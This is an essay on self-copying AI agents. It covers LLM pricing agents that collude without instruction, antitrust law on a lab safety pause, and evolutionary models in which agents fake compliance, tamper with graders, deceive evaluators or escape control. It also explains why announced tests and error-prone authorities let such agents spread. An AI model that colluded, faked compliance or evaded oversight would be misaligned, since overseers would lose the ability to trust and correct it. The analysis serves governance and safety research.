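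Authorities improved their chances of catching cartels by rewarding confessions. In 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee that the first member of a cartel to confess would escape prosecution, provided no investigation had started. Each member then had to worry that another would confess first. Nathan Miller found in 2009 that discoveries of cartels rose soon after the change and later fell below their old level, as we'd expect if the authorities first caught more of the existing cartels and then fewer new ones formed. Using a model, he estimated that the detection rate rose by about 60% and that the rate at which new cartels formed fell by about 60%. These are inferences, since nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden.

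### High prices without an agreement

Software can keep prices high without anyone conspiring. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Cartels use the same kind of punishment to deter members from undercutting each other, but nobody had taught it to the programs.

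Language models can learn to keep prices high without long trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments by Sara Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents reached high prices though nobody told them to collude. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the prompt added that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. A copy inherits its prompt, so selection for profit could favour wording that leads to collusion even if no owner intended it.

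*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites some evidence from real markets. In a study of German petrol stations, profit margins in places with two stations rose when both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. If the software had merely helped stations predict demand, a single adopter should have gained as well. The paper also cites signs of similar behaviour among sellers on Amazon.

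Collusion is harder with more firms, and a standard piece of game theory shows why. Suppose $n$ firms charge the monopoly price and share the profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the rest takes the whole profit for one round, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. Sticking to the high price pays only if

$$\delta \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n},$$

where $\delta$ is what a dollar in the next round is worth today. Two firms need a $\delta$ of at least 0.5, and ten firms need at least 0.9.

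*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a related model to show that differences in patience undermine collusion, because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting. Variety among agents therefore helps keep markets competitive, and a market full of copies of one agent loses that protection.

Faster reactions, by contrast, make collusion easier to sustain. A round lasts as long as rivals take to notice a price cut and respond. With interest at 10% a year, up to 11 firms can keep prices high under the formula if they take a year to respond, but about 3,800 can if they take a day. In practice, thousands of firms would struggle to settle on a price, so 3,800 is far too high as a forecast.

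### Policing agents that don't need to talk

Lee and Park (2026) conclude in *Faithful yet Collusive* that reading the reasoning agents write down before they act can't be the only safeguard against collusion. They tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model's written reasoning openly stated an aim to cooperate but misrepresented how the model arrived at its prices. The model whose reasoning described its pricing most accurately still kept prices above the competitive level.

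Even an inspector who understood exactly what the agents were doing might have no case. US and EU cartel law both require an agreement, or at least some contact between firms that takes the place of independent decisions. Two programs that each react to public prices may do so without either. The Justice Department had a stronger case when it sued RealPage, because competing landlords had supplied the private data that RealPage's software used to recommend rents. RealPage agreed to a settlement in 2025.

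Agents could also coordinate on things other than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided up markets among themselves without communicating.

Leniency wouldn't help much here. It works because somebody in the cartel knows about the collusion and can gain by confessing, whereas the owner of a pricing agent may not know that the agent is colluding. An authority would have to look at outcomes instead, such as prices that stay high while costs fall. It could also test agents against one another in a simulated market before release, which is impossible with human executives. But it would have to test many combinations, since an agent that competes with one rival may collude with another.

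### Would a safety pact be illegal?

The law is much clearer when companies do talk to each other. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work needs time to catch up (Amodei, 2026). The heads of several rival companies publicly agreed. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

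The main US law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements under the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat an agreement to pause AI development as illegal per se.

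The antitrust risk depends on how developers design the pause. If each company decides for itself to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement to pause together, although one company's failed test still restricts the others. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. Felstead points out that commitment, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause effective, but would also give a plaintiff proof of the agreement.

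Courts may not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead concedes that judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would fall mostly on outsiders, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

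A pact to limit copying would probably be harder to defend than a pause in research, because running copies are what the developers sell. Suppose they run 1,000 agents that each cost $5 a day and rent for $10, for a total daily profit of $5,000. If they agree to run only 800 and the price rises to $12, their profit rises to $5,600. A court would treat this as a clear case of a cartel, whatever the motive. An agreement to build in security that stops agents from copying themselves without permission would be easier to defend, since it doesn't limit how many agents anyone can sell.

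EU law raises similar problems. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans anticompetitive agreements, specifically including those that limit production or technical development. It allows an exception if an agreement brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. Two cases suggest where the line might fall. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among manufacturers to stop making the least efficient washing machines, partly because of the benefit to the environment. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

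Common standards for testing agents look more like the washing machine case. A pact to slow down is harder to justify because it deliberately holds back technical development, and the developers would have to prove that it made consumers better off.

### Ways to get permission

The question has already reached a US court. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. The complaint cites Amodei's remark that some discussions would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that any company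 may slow down by itself but object to the companies doing so together. Public support for a proposal is not necessarily an agreement, so the case may depend on what the companies promised each other.

Companies can ask the US agencies for an opinion in advance, but an answer often takes months, according to Just Security. A law on joint research reduces the damages that companies might have to pay, provided they notify the government, but it suits formal joint ventures better than quick exchanges about a new danger. Evan Miller, a lawyer, is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for safety work than the debate suggests.

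The agencies could also publish general guidance. In 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) quotes the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division as saying that new guidelines are key to certainty. But guidance doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses.

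Congress could give firmer protection. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from July, would protect companies that share information or assistance for certain AI security purposes. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for those purposes, and price-fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. An exemption for sharing security information wouldn't necessarily cover an agreement to slow down or to limit copies.

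An older law, the Defense Production Act, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law that required developers to stop at specified levels of capability. Obeying a law is not a conspiracy, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear, but the government would have to set and enforce the limits.

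Officials have so far been sceptical of AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, though he was giving a personal opinion (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. European officials seem no keener. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports Ribera's view that competition reduces risk. It adds that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them.

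### Safety measure or cartel?

Supporters of an exemption argue that if a careful developer slowed down alone, a less careful one would take its place. They also argue that uncertainty about the law prevents cooperation that would probably be legal. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on the market. Companies may avoid testing unreleased models this way partly because of antitrust worries, though they also have trade secrets to protect.

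Opponents think an exemption would mainly protect the companies that asked for it. Ferguson worries about regulations that keep new competitors out while existing companies stop competing with each other. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) and found little support for an exemption, though many respondents wanted clearer guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

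The two sides disagree more about limits on output than about sharing test results. The case for protecting joint tests is fairly strong, because joint tests can improve safety without raising prices. A private limit on copies is much harder to justify, because it pays the developers (an extra $600 a day in the example above) whether or not it makes anyone safer. If a government set the same limit of 800 agents and auctioned the places, bidders would pay up to $7 a day for each, and most of the profit from scarcity would go to the public. Developers would then have much less reason to ask for a tighter limit than safety requires.

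## Would control breed agents that evade it?

A government limit on copies avoids the antitrust problem, but agents may still find ways around it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want complete control because they expect agents to evade anything less. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that imperfect containment is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", as antibiotics do by favouring resistant bacteria.

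Control can breed agents that evade it even if no agent wants to escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. If an authority cuts the copies of every agent it catches, the agents it misses will make up a growing share of those that remain, regardless of why it missed them.

But selection for evasion doesn't guarantee that evaders will outcompete other agents. A variant that can evade control has to arise first, and evading usually puts an agent at some disadvantage.

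### Four kinds of agent under a penalty

Lo and Zhao, who also modelled how people might favour helpful agents by restoring them after crashes, examine what happens when an authority punishes misbehaviour directly. The authority judges each agent. If it decides that an agent is misbehaving, it cuts the number of copies the agent leaves by a fraction $\pi$, the replication penalty. It is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, so it lets that share of misbehaving agents through and penalizes the same share of well-behaved ones. An agent with no costs or penalties would leave $m$ copies per round. Four types compete, and copies inherit their parent's type:

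| Type | What it does | Average copies per round |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Puts all its resources into copying itself | $m[1-(1-\varepsilon)\pi]$ |
| Compliant | Serves people, at a cost $c$ | $m(1-c)(1-\varepsilon\pi)$ |
| Apparently compliant | Misbehaves, but pays $c_D$ to pass every check | $m(1-c_D)$ |
| Evading | Pays $c_E$ to copy itself outside the authority's channels | $m(1-c_E)$ |

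The type that leaves the most copies takes over. Compliant agents beat self-directed ones only if the penalty is above

$$\pi_L = \frac{c}{1-2\varepsilon+c\varepsilon},$$

and they beat the other two types only if it is below

$$\pi_U = \frac{\min(c_D, c_E)-c}{\varepsilon(1-c)}.$$

The penalty has a lower limit because serving people reduces how many copies an agent makes, and the penalty for misbehaving must reduce them by more. Past the upper limit, a harsher penalty still does nothing to agents that fake compliance or copy themselves out of reach, but it hurts the compliant agents that the authority penalizes by mistake.

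In Lo and Zhao's example, serving people costs an agent 10% of its copies, faking costs 15%, evading costs 20%, and the authority is wrong 10% of the time. Compliance then wins only if the penalty is between about 12.3% and 55.6%. With $m$ set to 1, the four types leave these numbers of copies:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Apparently compliant | Evading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
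| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

The 90% penalty would appear to work. Openly misbehaving agents would almost vanish within a few rounds. Fakes would then slowly replace the compliant agents, becoming equally common after about 186 rounds if they started at one in a thousand. As fakes spread, the share of agents failing inspection would fall from about 10% towards zero, because the authority wrongly fails some compliant agents but never fails a fake.

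Lo and Zhao point to recent cases in which AI systems hid misbehaviour from their overseers or tampered with the software that graded them. These cases show that some systems can fake compliance, but not how many copies they would lose by doing so. Nobody has measured the losses that the model assumes, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

### How accurate does the authority have to be?

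The authority's error rate matters a great deal. With the other numbers unchanged, the range of penalties that favour compliance narrows quickly as errors increase:

| Error rate | Penalties that favour compliance |
|---|---|
| 1% | Above 10.2% |
| 5% | Above 11.0% |
| 10% | 12.3% to 55.6% |
| 20% | 16.1% to 27.8% |
| 25% | 19.0% to 22.2% |
| 30% | None |

Below an error rate of about 5.6%, the upper limit disappears, and the authority can safely block all copying by agents that fail. Above about 27%, no penalty works.

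The model uses one error rate for both missing self-directed agents and wrongly penalizing compliant ones, but only the wrongful penalties create the upper limit. Suppose the authority misses 18% of self-directed agents but wrongly penalizes only 2% of compliant ones. The average error rate is still 10%, but now any penalty above about 12.5% favours compliance. The authority should therefore give agents the benefit of the doubt when it is unsure and punish hard when it is confident. A quick way for owners to appeal would also help.

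Lo and Zhao also assume that fakes always pass. If the authority caught even one fake in ten, the same rate at which it wrongly penalizes compliant agents, harsher penalties would no longer favour faking over compliance. Agents could still evade the authority, but with the example's numbers they would always leave fewer copies than compliant agents. Even under a 100% penalty, compliant agents would leave 0.81 copies and evading ones 0.80.

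Accuracy doesn't help if faking compliance reduces an agent's copying less than complying does. If faking meant 8% fewer copies and complying meant 10% fewer, fakes would outcompete compliant agents however large the penalty, even if the authority never misjudged an honest agent. This could easily happen with a short test that agents can recognize, since an agent would only have to behave well while taking it. Unannounced checks on agents at work would reduce the advantage of faking, because an agent that has to behave well nearly all the time gains little from misbehaving the rest of the time.

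### What happens when the controls end?

Even if the authority gets all this right and nearly every agent is compliant, self-directed agents will start to gain again if the penalties stop, because an agent that serves people still makes fewer copies of itself. In Lo and Zhao's example, it makes 5% fewer each round, and people give compliant agents no other advantage. The ratio of compliant to self-directed agents then falls to $0.95^{50}$, or about 7.7%, of its starting value in 50 rounds. A population that was 99% compliant would be 88% compliant after 50 rounds, 37% after 100 and 4% after 150. If agents copied themselves once a day, 150 rounds would take five months.

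The decline can be much slower if people still favour helpful agents to some extent. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases, in which helpful behaviour would eventually settle at 48%, 38% and 20%. During the first 50 rounds, it averaged at least 87% in all three. The populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 rounds to approach their final levels. An authority that lifted its controls for a 50-round trial would probably conclude that it no longer needed them. Yet in the worst case, the final level of 20% was below the one third that humans needed to survive in the model.

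The outcome also depends on which agents remain when control ends. If the authority has eliminated all self-directed agents, they can't return until a new variant arises. But if agents that only appear compliant have already taken over, they will stop spending resources on the disguise. Behaviour will seem to change suddenly, even though selection replaced the truly compliant agents long before.

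Control might also weaken without anyone deciding to end it. In another version of the model, the strength of the penalty depends on how many people can still check AI systems without relying on AI. Keeping that ability helps people only when AI fails and is a disadvantage the rest of the time. With one set of numbers, 40% of people have to keep it for control to work, but selection among people maintains that share only if the chance of a major AI failure is at least 12% per human generation. More reliable AI therefore leads to weaker control. Human evolution is too slow to make this a practical concern, but an agency could repeat the process within a few budget rounds by cutting human inspectors because the automated ones hadn't failed lately.

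### When deception pays

In Lo and Zhao's model, faking compliance protects an agent from penalties but doesn't gain it extra copies. Harris considers the case where deceiving people does gain an AI extra copies, for example because evaluators give more computing power to AIs that seem useful. In this part of his model, an AI's fitness is the sum of what it gains by being useful and what it gains by deceiving its evaluators.

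Harris proves that selection then pushes both usefulness and deception to their maximum. Suppose usefulness gives an AI up to 1.5 copies per round and deception adds up to 0.1 more. A fully useful, honest AI leaves 1.5 copies, while an equally useful AI that is as deceptive as possible leaves 1.6. If one AI in a thousand is such a deceiver at the start and the rest are fully useful and honest, the deceivers equal the honest AIs in number after about 107 rounds.

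The proof needs strong assumptions. Fitness must have an upper limit. Every AI must have at least a fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which makes only exact copies of itself, so that the population can't lose a successful design. A single AI must also be able to come close to maximum usefulness and maximum deception at once. If deceiving people takes resources away from useful work, the fittest AI might be only slightly deceptive, or not at all. Harris's AIs also don't communicate, merge their code or adjust their designs to what people do.

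Boudry thinks deception currently lowers an AI's fitness, because developers retrain models when they see it. That is probably true of the deception they see. But retraining against clumsy deception leaves skilful deception in place, so it might make the average deceiver more skilful instead of making deception rarer.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as scores on a well-defined task, so that AIs gain nothing by impressing people. This would remove one reason for deception to evolve, but AIs that exploited flaws in the task would still spread. The silent calculators in the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues evolved under a payment rule that involved no human judgement. Some of the things an authority cares about most, such as whether an agent has misled a stranger, are also hard to test automatically.

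Harris notes that having nearly all AIs end up with high fitness and good behaviour would offer little reassurance if a single bad one can cause a catastrophe.

### One evader in a million

Large populations make rare events likely. Suppose an authority oversees a million copies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of undergoing a change that lets it evade control. The chance of at least one evader is

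$$1-\left(1-10^{-6}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

With 100,000 copies the chance is about 10%, and with ten million it is almost 100%. If the million copies face the same risk in each of five rounds, the chance rises to more than 99%.

A single evader may still die out by luck. In an earlier example, each escaped agent made two copies per round, and the authority caught a more elusive variant only 40% of the time. If the authority catches each copy independently of the others, a lineage that starts with one such agent has a 44% chance of dying out. But the chance that ten separate lineages all die out is about three in ten thousand.

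Requiring two rare changes instead of one makes evasion far less likely, as it does with cancer. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance and an agent needs both at once, the chance that any of the million copies evades control in a given round falls from 63% to about one in a million. This only works if both barriers are in place from the start. If the authority adds the second barrier after agents have learned to get past the first, it faces a large population that needs just one more change. Farmers have had much the same problem with insects.

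### How insects overcame Bt crops

Since 1996, farmers have grown crops with genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), which make the plants poisonous to certain insects. By 2019 they had planted more than a billion hectares in total. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* reports that cases of insects evolving enough resistance to cause practical problems rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 by 2020. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* reports that these cases involved 11 pest species in seven countries. This rise in resistance supports the claim by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, though Bt crops have also reduced spraying and helped to eradicate some pests locally.

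The main defence is a refuge, an area of ordinary plants where insects without resistance can survive. It works best when resistance is rare and recessive, meaning that an insect needs two resistant copies of a gene to survive on the crop. If one copy in a thousand is resistant, about one insect in 500 carries a single resistant copy, but only one in a million carries two. That survivor will almost certainly mate with an insect from the refuge. Their offspring each get one resistant copy, and the crop kills them. *Critical Facets of European Corn Borer Adult Movement Ecology* explains that the crop has to be very poisonous for this to work, because a weaker dose would let insects with one resistant copy live.

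*Applying a computer model to evaluate the evolution of resistance* estimates how long refuges delay resistance in the western corn rootworm. Resistance took 6 generations to evolve without a refuge and 20 with refuges on 40% of the land. Crops with two toxins stayed effective longer than crops with one, but the advantage was smaller when the insects already had some resistance to one of the toxins. Resistance also evolved sooner when the model started from higher, more realistic frequencies of resistance genes.

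Refuges also depend on resistance being a handicap where there is no poison, or at least on the crop still harming resistant insects somewhat. However, *Inheritance and Fitness Cost of Laboratory-Selected Resistance to Cry1Ab in Hyphantria cunea* describes a laboratory strain of moth that became 45 times more resistant in eight generations, with no apparent handicap. Farmers also don't always plant refuges, because doing so means losing part of the harvest to pests. Selling ordinary and Bt seed premixed solves that problem, but *Selection Behavior of the Beet Armyworm* cites models in which mixing speeds up resistance because caterpillars crawl between plants.

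Refuges wouldn't work the same way for AI agents, because agents don't mate. An evading agent copies itself whole, so every descendant inherits its trait at full strength, however many harmless agents are nearby. More useful lessons are to combine several controls from the start and to look for resistance early. In the United States and Canada, companies that developed Bt seed have to test insect populations for resistance every year.

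### Treating cancer without trying to eliminate it

Cancer cells don't mate either, so their resistance to drugs may be a better guide. Doctors usually give the highest dose a patient can tolerate. This kills the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones with no competition. In 2009 Robert Gatenby and colleagues proposed adaptive therapy, in which doctors stop treatment while many sensitive cells are still alive. *Adaptive cancer therapy* explains that resistance takes energy, so resistant cells do better than sensitive ones during treatment but worse without it. If treatment pauses, the sensitive cells grow back and hold the resistant ones down.

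A team at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida began the first trial in 2015, in men with advanced prostate cancer. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues describe the model behind it, which has three competing types of cancer cell, in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (2017). Doctors gave the drug abiraterone until PSA, a blood protein that indicates the amount of cancer, had fallen by half. They then stopped the drug until PSA returned to its original level.

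*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* gives the later results. The cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress in the 17 men on adaptive therapy, compared with 14.3 months in 16 men on standard treatment. Median survival was 58.5 months with adaptive therapy and 31.3 months with standard treatment. The men on adaptive therapy were off the drug 46% of the time, and four of them still had stable disease after 53 to 70 months.

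These are large differences, but each group had only 16 or 17 men, and the men chose their own treatment. *Response to Mistry* concedes that the trial had no randomized control group but argues that the two groups were similar in PSA levels and tumour grade. Groups this small could still have differed in other ways that mattered. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* reports that earlier trials of hormone treatment on a fixed on-off schedule found little or no benefit. Adaptive therapy may have done better because it responds to each patient's tumour. A randomized trial should help to settle this, and ANZUP, the cancer-trials group running it, lists it as in follow-up.

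Adaptive therapy also won't suit every cancer. *Beyond Darwin* concludes that it helps most when doctors can monitor the response, sensitive and resistant cells compete, and resistance has some disadvantage. *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer* found that the therapy's success in mice with lung cancer depended on how crowding affected the cancer cells' growth and how readily those cells could evolve.

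An authority could try something similar by tolerating some agents that it knows how to catch, so that they compete with those it doesn't. In Lo and Zhao's example, a 90% penalty in every round favours fakes. If the authority applied it only every second round, compliant agents would do better than fakes, leaving 0.737 copies over two rounds compared with 0.723. A steady 45% penalty would work just as well, so the benefit comes from penalising less, not from alternating.

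Competition is harder to arrange. Fraudulent agents compete with honest ones for the same customers, but an escaped agent running on hijacked machines may not compete with legal agents for anything. A patient can also live for years with a stable tumour, whereas an authority that deliberately tolerated fraudulent agents would have to justify this to their victims.

### Why smallpox didn't escape

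The eradication of smallpox is the best evidence that imperfect control can succeed. Vaccination never reached everyone, yet the last natural infection was in 1977. The last confirmed case of rinderpest, a cattle disease, was in 2001. Selection for evading the vaccines must have existed, but no variant that could evade them took over.

Rough arithmetic shows how a disease can die out before it evolves to evade a vaccine. Suppose each smallpox patient would infect five others if nobody were immune, but 85% of people are. Each patient then infects 0.75 others on average. An outbreak that starts with 10,000 patients shrinks to about one after 32 rounds of infection, and causes about 40,000 infections in all. If each infection has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a variant that evades the vaccine, the chance that one appears is about 4%. If control were weaker and each patient infected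 0.98 others, the outbreak would still end, but after about 500,000 infections, and the chance of an evading variant would be about 39%.

So control doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to shrink the population quickly. The claim by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry better describes controls that go on for years without eliminating their target, such as antibiotics and Bt crops.

Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It infected only humans, its rash made patients easy to find, and the vaccine trained the immune system to recognize many parts of the virus at once. An escaped agent might give no outward sign, and someone could keep its files on a disk for years and then restart it.

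Boudry expects an outcome between eradication and disaster. He compares escaped agents to computer viruses, some of which rewrite their own code to evade antivirus software. Defenders have always caught up long before a virus reached every computer, and he expects them to use obedient AIs to hunt down escaped ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But people write computer viruses, and most viruses don't evolve once released, so the record is weak evidence about defending against software that does. An endless arms race would also require spending on defence indefinitely.

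### Does exact copying solve the problem?

A computer that checks digital signatures can refuse every altered agent, whereas doctors can't inspect every new bacterium and reject the mutants. On such computers, the one-in-a-million accident in the earlier example practically never happens. This is the strongest reply to comparisons with antibiotics and pesticides, because signature checks cut off the supply of variants instead of eliminating them afterwards.

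Even if every computer checked signatures and agents kept no changing notes, an exact copy would be only as safe as the original. Tests can miss the rare failures that Müller and colleagues worry about, and copying multiplies them. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in every million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 1% chance of revealing this. If the agent passes and a million copies each do 100 tasks a day, together they will do something dangerous about 100 times a day.

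Exact copying also makes inheritance perfect. In Harris's model, the fittest design can take over because copies are locked, and if that design is deceptive, its copies stay deceptive. Signatures therefore prevent new variants from arising but don't weaken selection among the variants an authority has already approved.

Mistakes are easier to correct when the agents are exact copies. When a drug fails to kill every bacterium, the survivors may be the resistant ones, which pass their resistance to the next generation. Exact copies of an agent have no such differences, so none of them can have evolved a way around a revoked signature.

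## Can one country or company do it alone?

Computers that check signatures will reject altered agents, but a government can require this check only within its reach. Bostrom argued that local control fails because a power that accepts the burdens of control falls behind rivals that don't. Whether that happens depends on how fast the unregulated part of the world grows and whether the regulated part can slow that growth.

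Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of the world's computing power for AI lies outside the rules, and that its ratio to the rest grows by 40% a year. The computing power outside the rules would equal the rest in about 14 years, or in under seven if the ratio doubled every year. Starting with 0.1% outside instead of 1% would add about seven years in the slower case and a little over three in the faster one.

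This happens only if the ratio keeps growing. If computing power grows equally fast on both sides, the outside share stays at 1%. If the regulated side doubles its computing power every year, the outsiders have to quadruple theirs every year for the ratio to double. By the time they caught up, they would have had to buy or build nearly 10,000 times as much computing power as they started with.

Outsiders could do harm long before they caught up, though. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Strict rules in one country wouldn't protect its computers from a swarm that started in another.

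### Ships that choose their regulator

Ship owners have been able to choose their regulator for a century. A ship is subject to the laws of the country whose flag it flies, and some countries register almost any ship for a fee. Critics call these registries flags of convenience. In 1922 an American company moved two liners to Panama's register so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, though few of the owners live there.

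Coastal countries responded by checking ships in port. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil off the coast of France. Four years later, 14 European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships that called at their ports. Inspectors can hold an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it, and they focus more on ships whose flags have bad records. Owners therefore have a reason to avoid the worst flags, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands now have good records.

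A single country can set the standard if enough ships need its ports. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, a 1990 American law required new oil tankers visiting US ports to have double hulls. An international rule followed in 1992.

Ports have less power over fishing boats, which can pass their catch to another ship at sea. Since 2016, the members of an international agreement have had to turn away boats they suspect of illegal fishing, but such a boat can still land its catch if it finds one port that doesn't check. The *Thunder* fished illegally in the Southern Ocean for years under a series of names and flags. Nigeria struck it from its register in 2015, while activists were chasing it. The chase lasted 110 days and ended when the ship sank.

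### Taxing profits that move

Profits can move more easily than ships, because a company can often shift them to another country on paper. Governments have cut corporate tax rates to attract profits or keep them. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average rate fell from about 32% in 2000 to under 24% in 2020. Competition lowered rates but didn't eliminate the tax, and revenue from it held up as a share of the economy.

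In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15% for large multinationals. If a company books €100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, its home country can collect the missing €10 million. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The company then saves nothing by moving its profits, and the low-tax country may as well collect the €10 million itself.

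This works even if some tax havens refuse to join, but it is much weaker if a large country resists. The United States objected and threatened retaliatory taxes. In January 2026 the other countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from most of the scheme, although low-tax countries can still collect the difference themselves.

### How the Montreal Protocol closed the gap

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs and other ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Only about two dozen countries signed at first, and any country that stayed out could have taken over the business that members were giving up.

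The treaty dealt with this by restricting trade. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members, and later had to stop selling to them. The restrictions also covered products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers, and more of them as other countries joined. The economist Scott Barrett thinks the threat was so effective that members hardly ever had to carry it out.

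Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply. China and India held out until the richer members set up a fund in 1990 to help pay for the change, and both joined within two years. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and the world has now phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals. It helped that companies could develop substitutes at a reasonable cost, and that the largest producer, DuPont, expected to sell them.

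Outsiders could also detect cheating without inspecting factories. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Matt Rigby and colleagues then used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards.

The ports and the Montreal Protocol worked because the members controlled something outsiders needed and could make compliance a condition of getting it. The same approach could work for agents that sell their services. A country with a large market could apply its rules to every agent that serves its residents, wherever the servers are. An escaped agent has no paying customers to lose, but it still needs a model and chips.

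### Models that anyone can download

The model is the easier of the two to get. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete.

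Raschka notes that labs may reach a given score before they release anything, so the gap to the best private models is probably wider. Even so, if one country barred its companies from offering a model that was very good at copying itself, an equally capable model might be available to download within about half a year, unless the developers of open-weight models accepted the same rule.

Once a model's weights are published, recalling them would require deleting them from every disk that holds a copy. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it fits on an ordinary hard disk. Anyone with a copy can run it offline and remove its safeguards by further training. A government could stop its own companies from publishing weights, and Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. An American ban wouldn't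 have applied to Chinese developers.

Customers may also switch to foreign models that are worse but cheaper. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) points out that Chinese models can spread without beating American ones, as long as they are useful and easy to get. If a safety rule made American agents more expensive, customers abroad would have another reason to choose Chinese ones. Selection would then continue among agents running on models the rule didn't cover.

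### Chips are harder to copy

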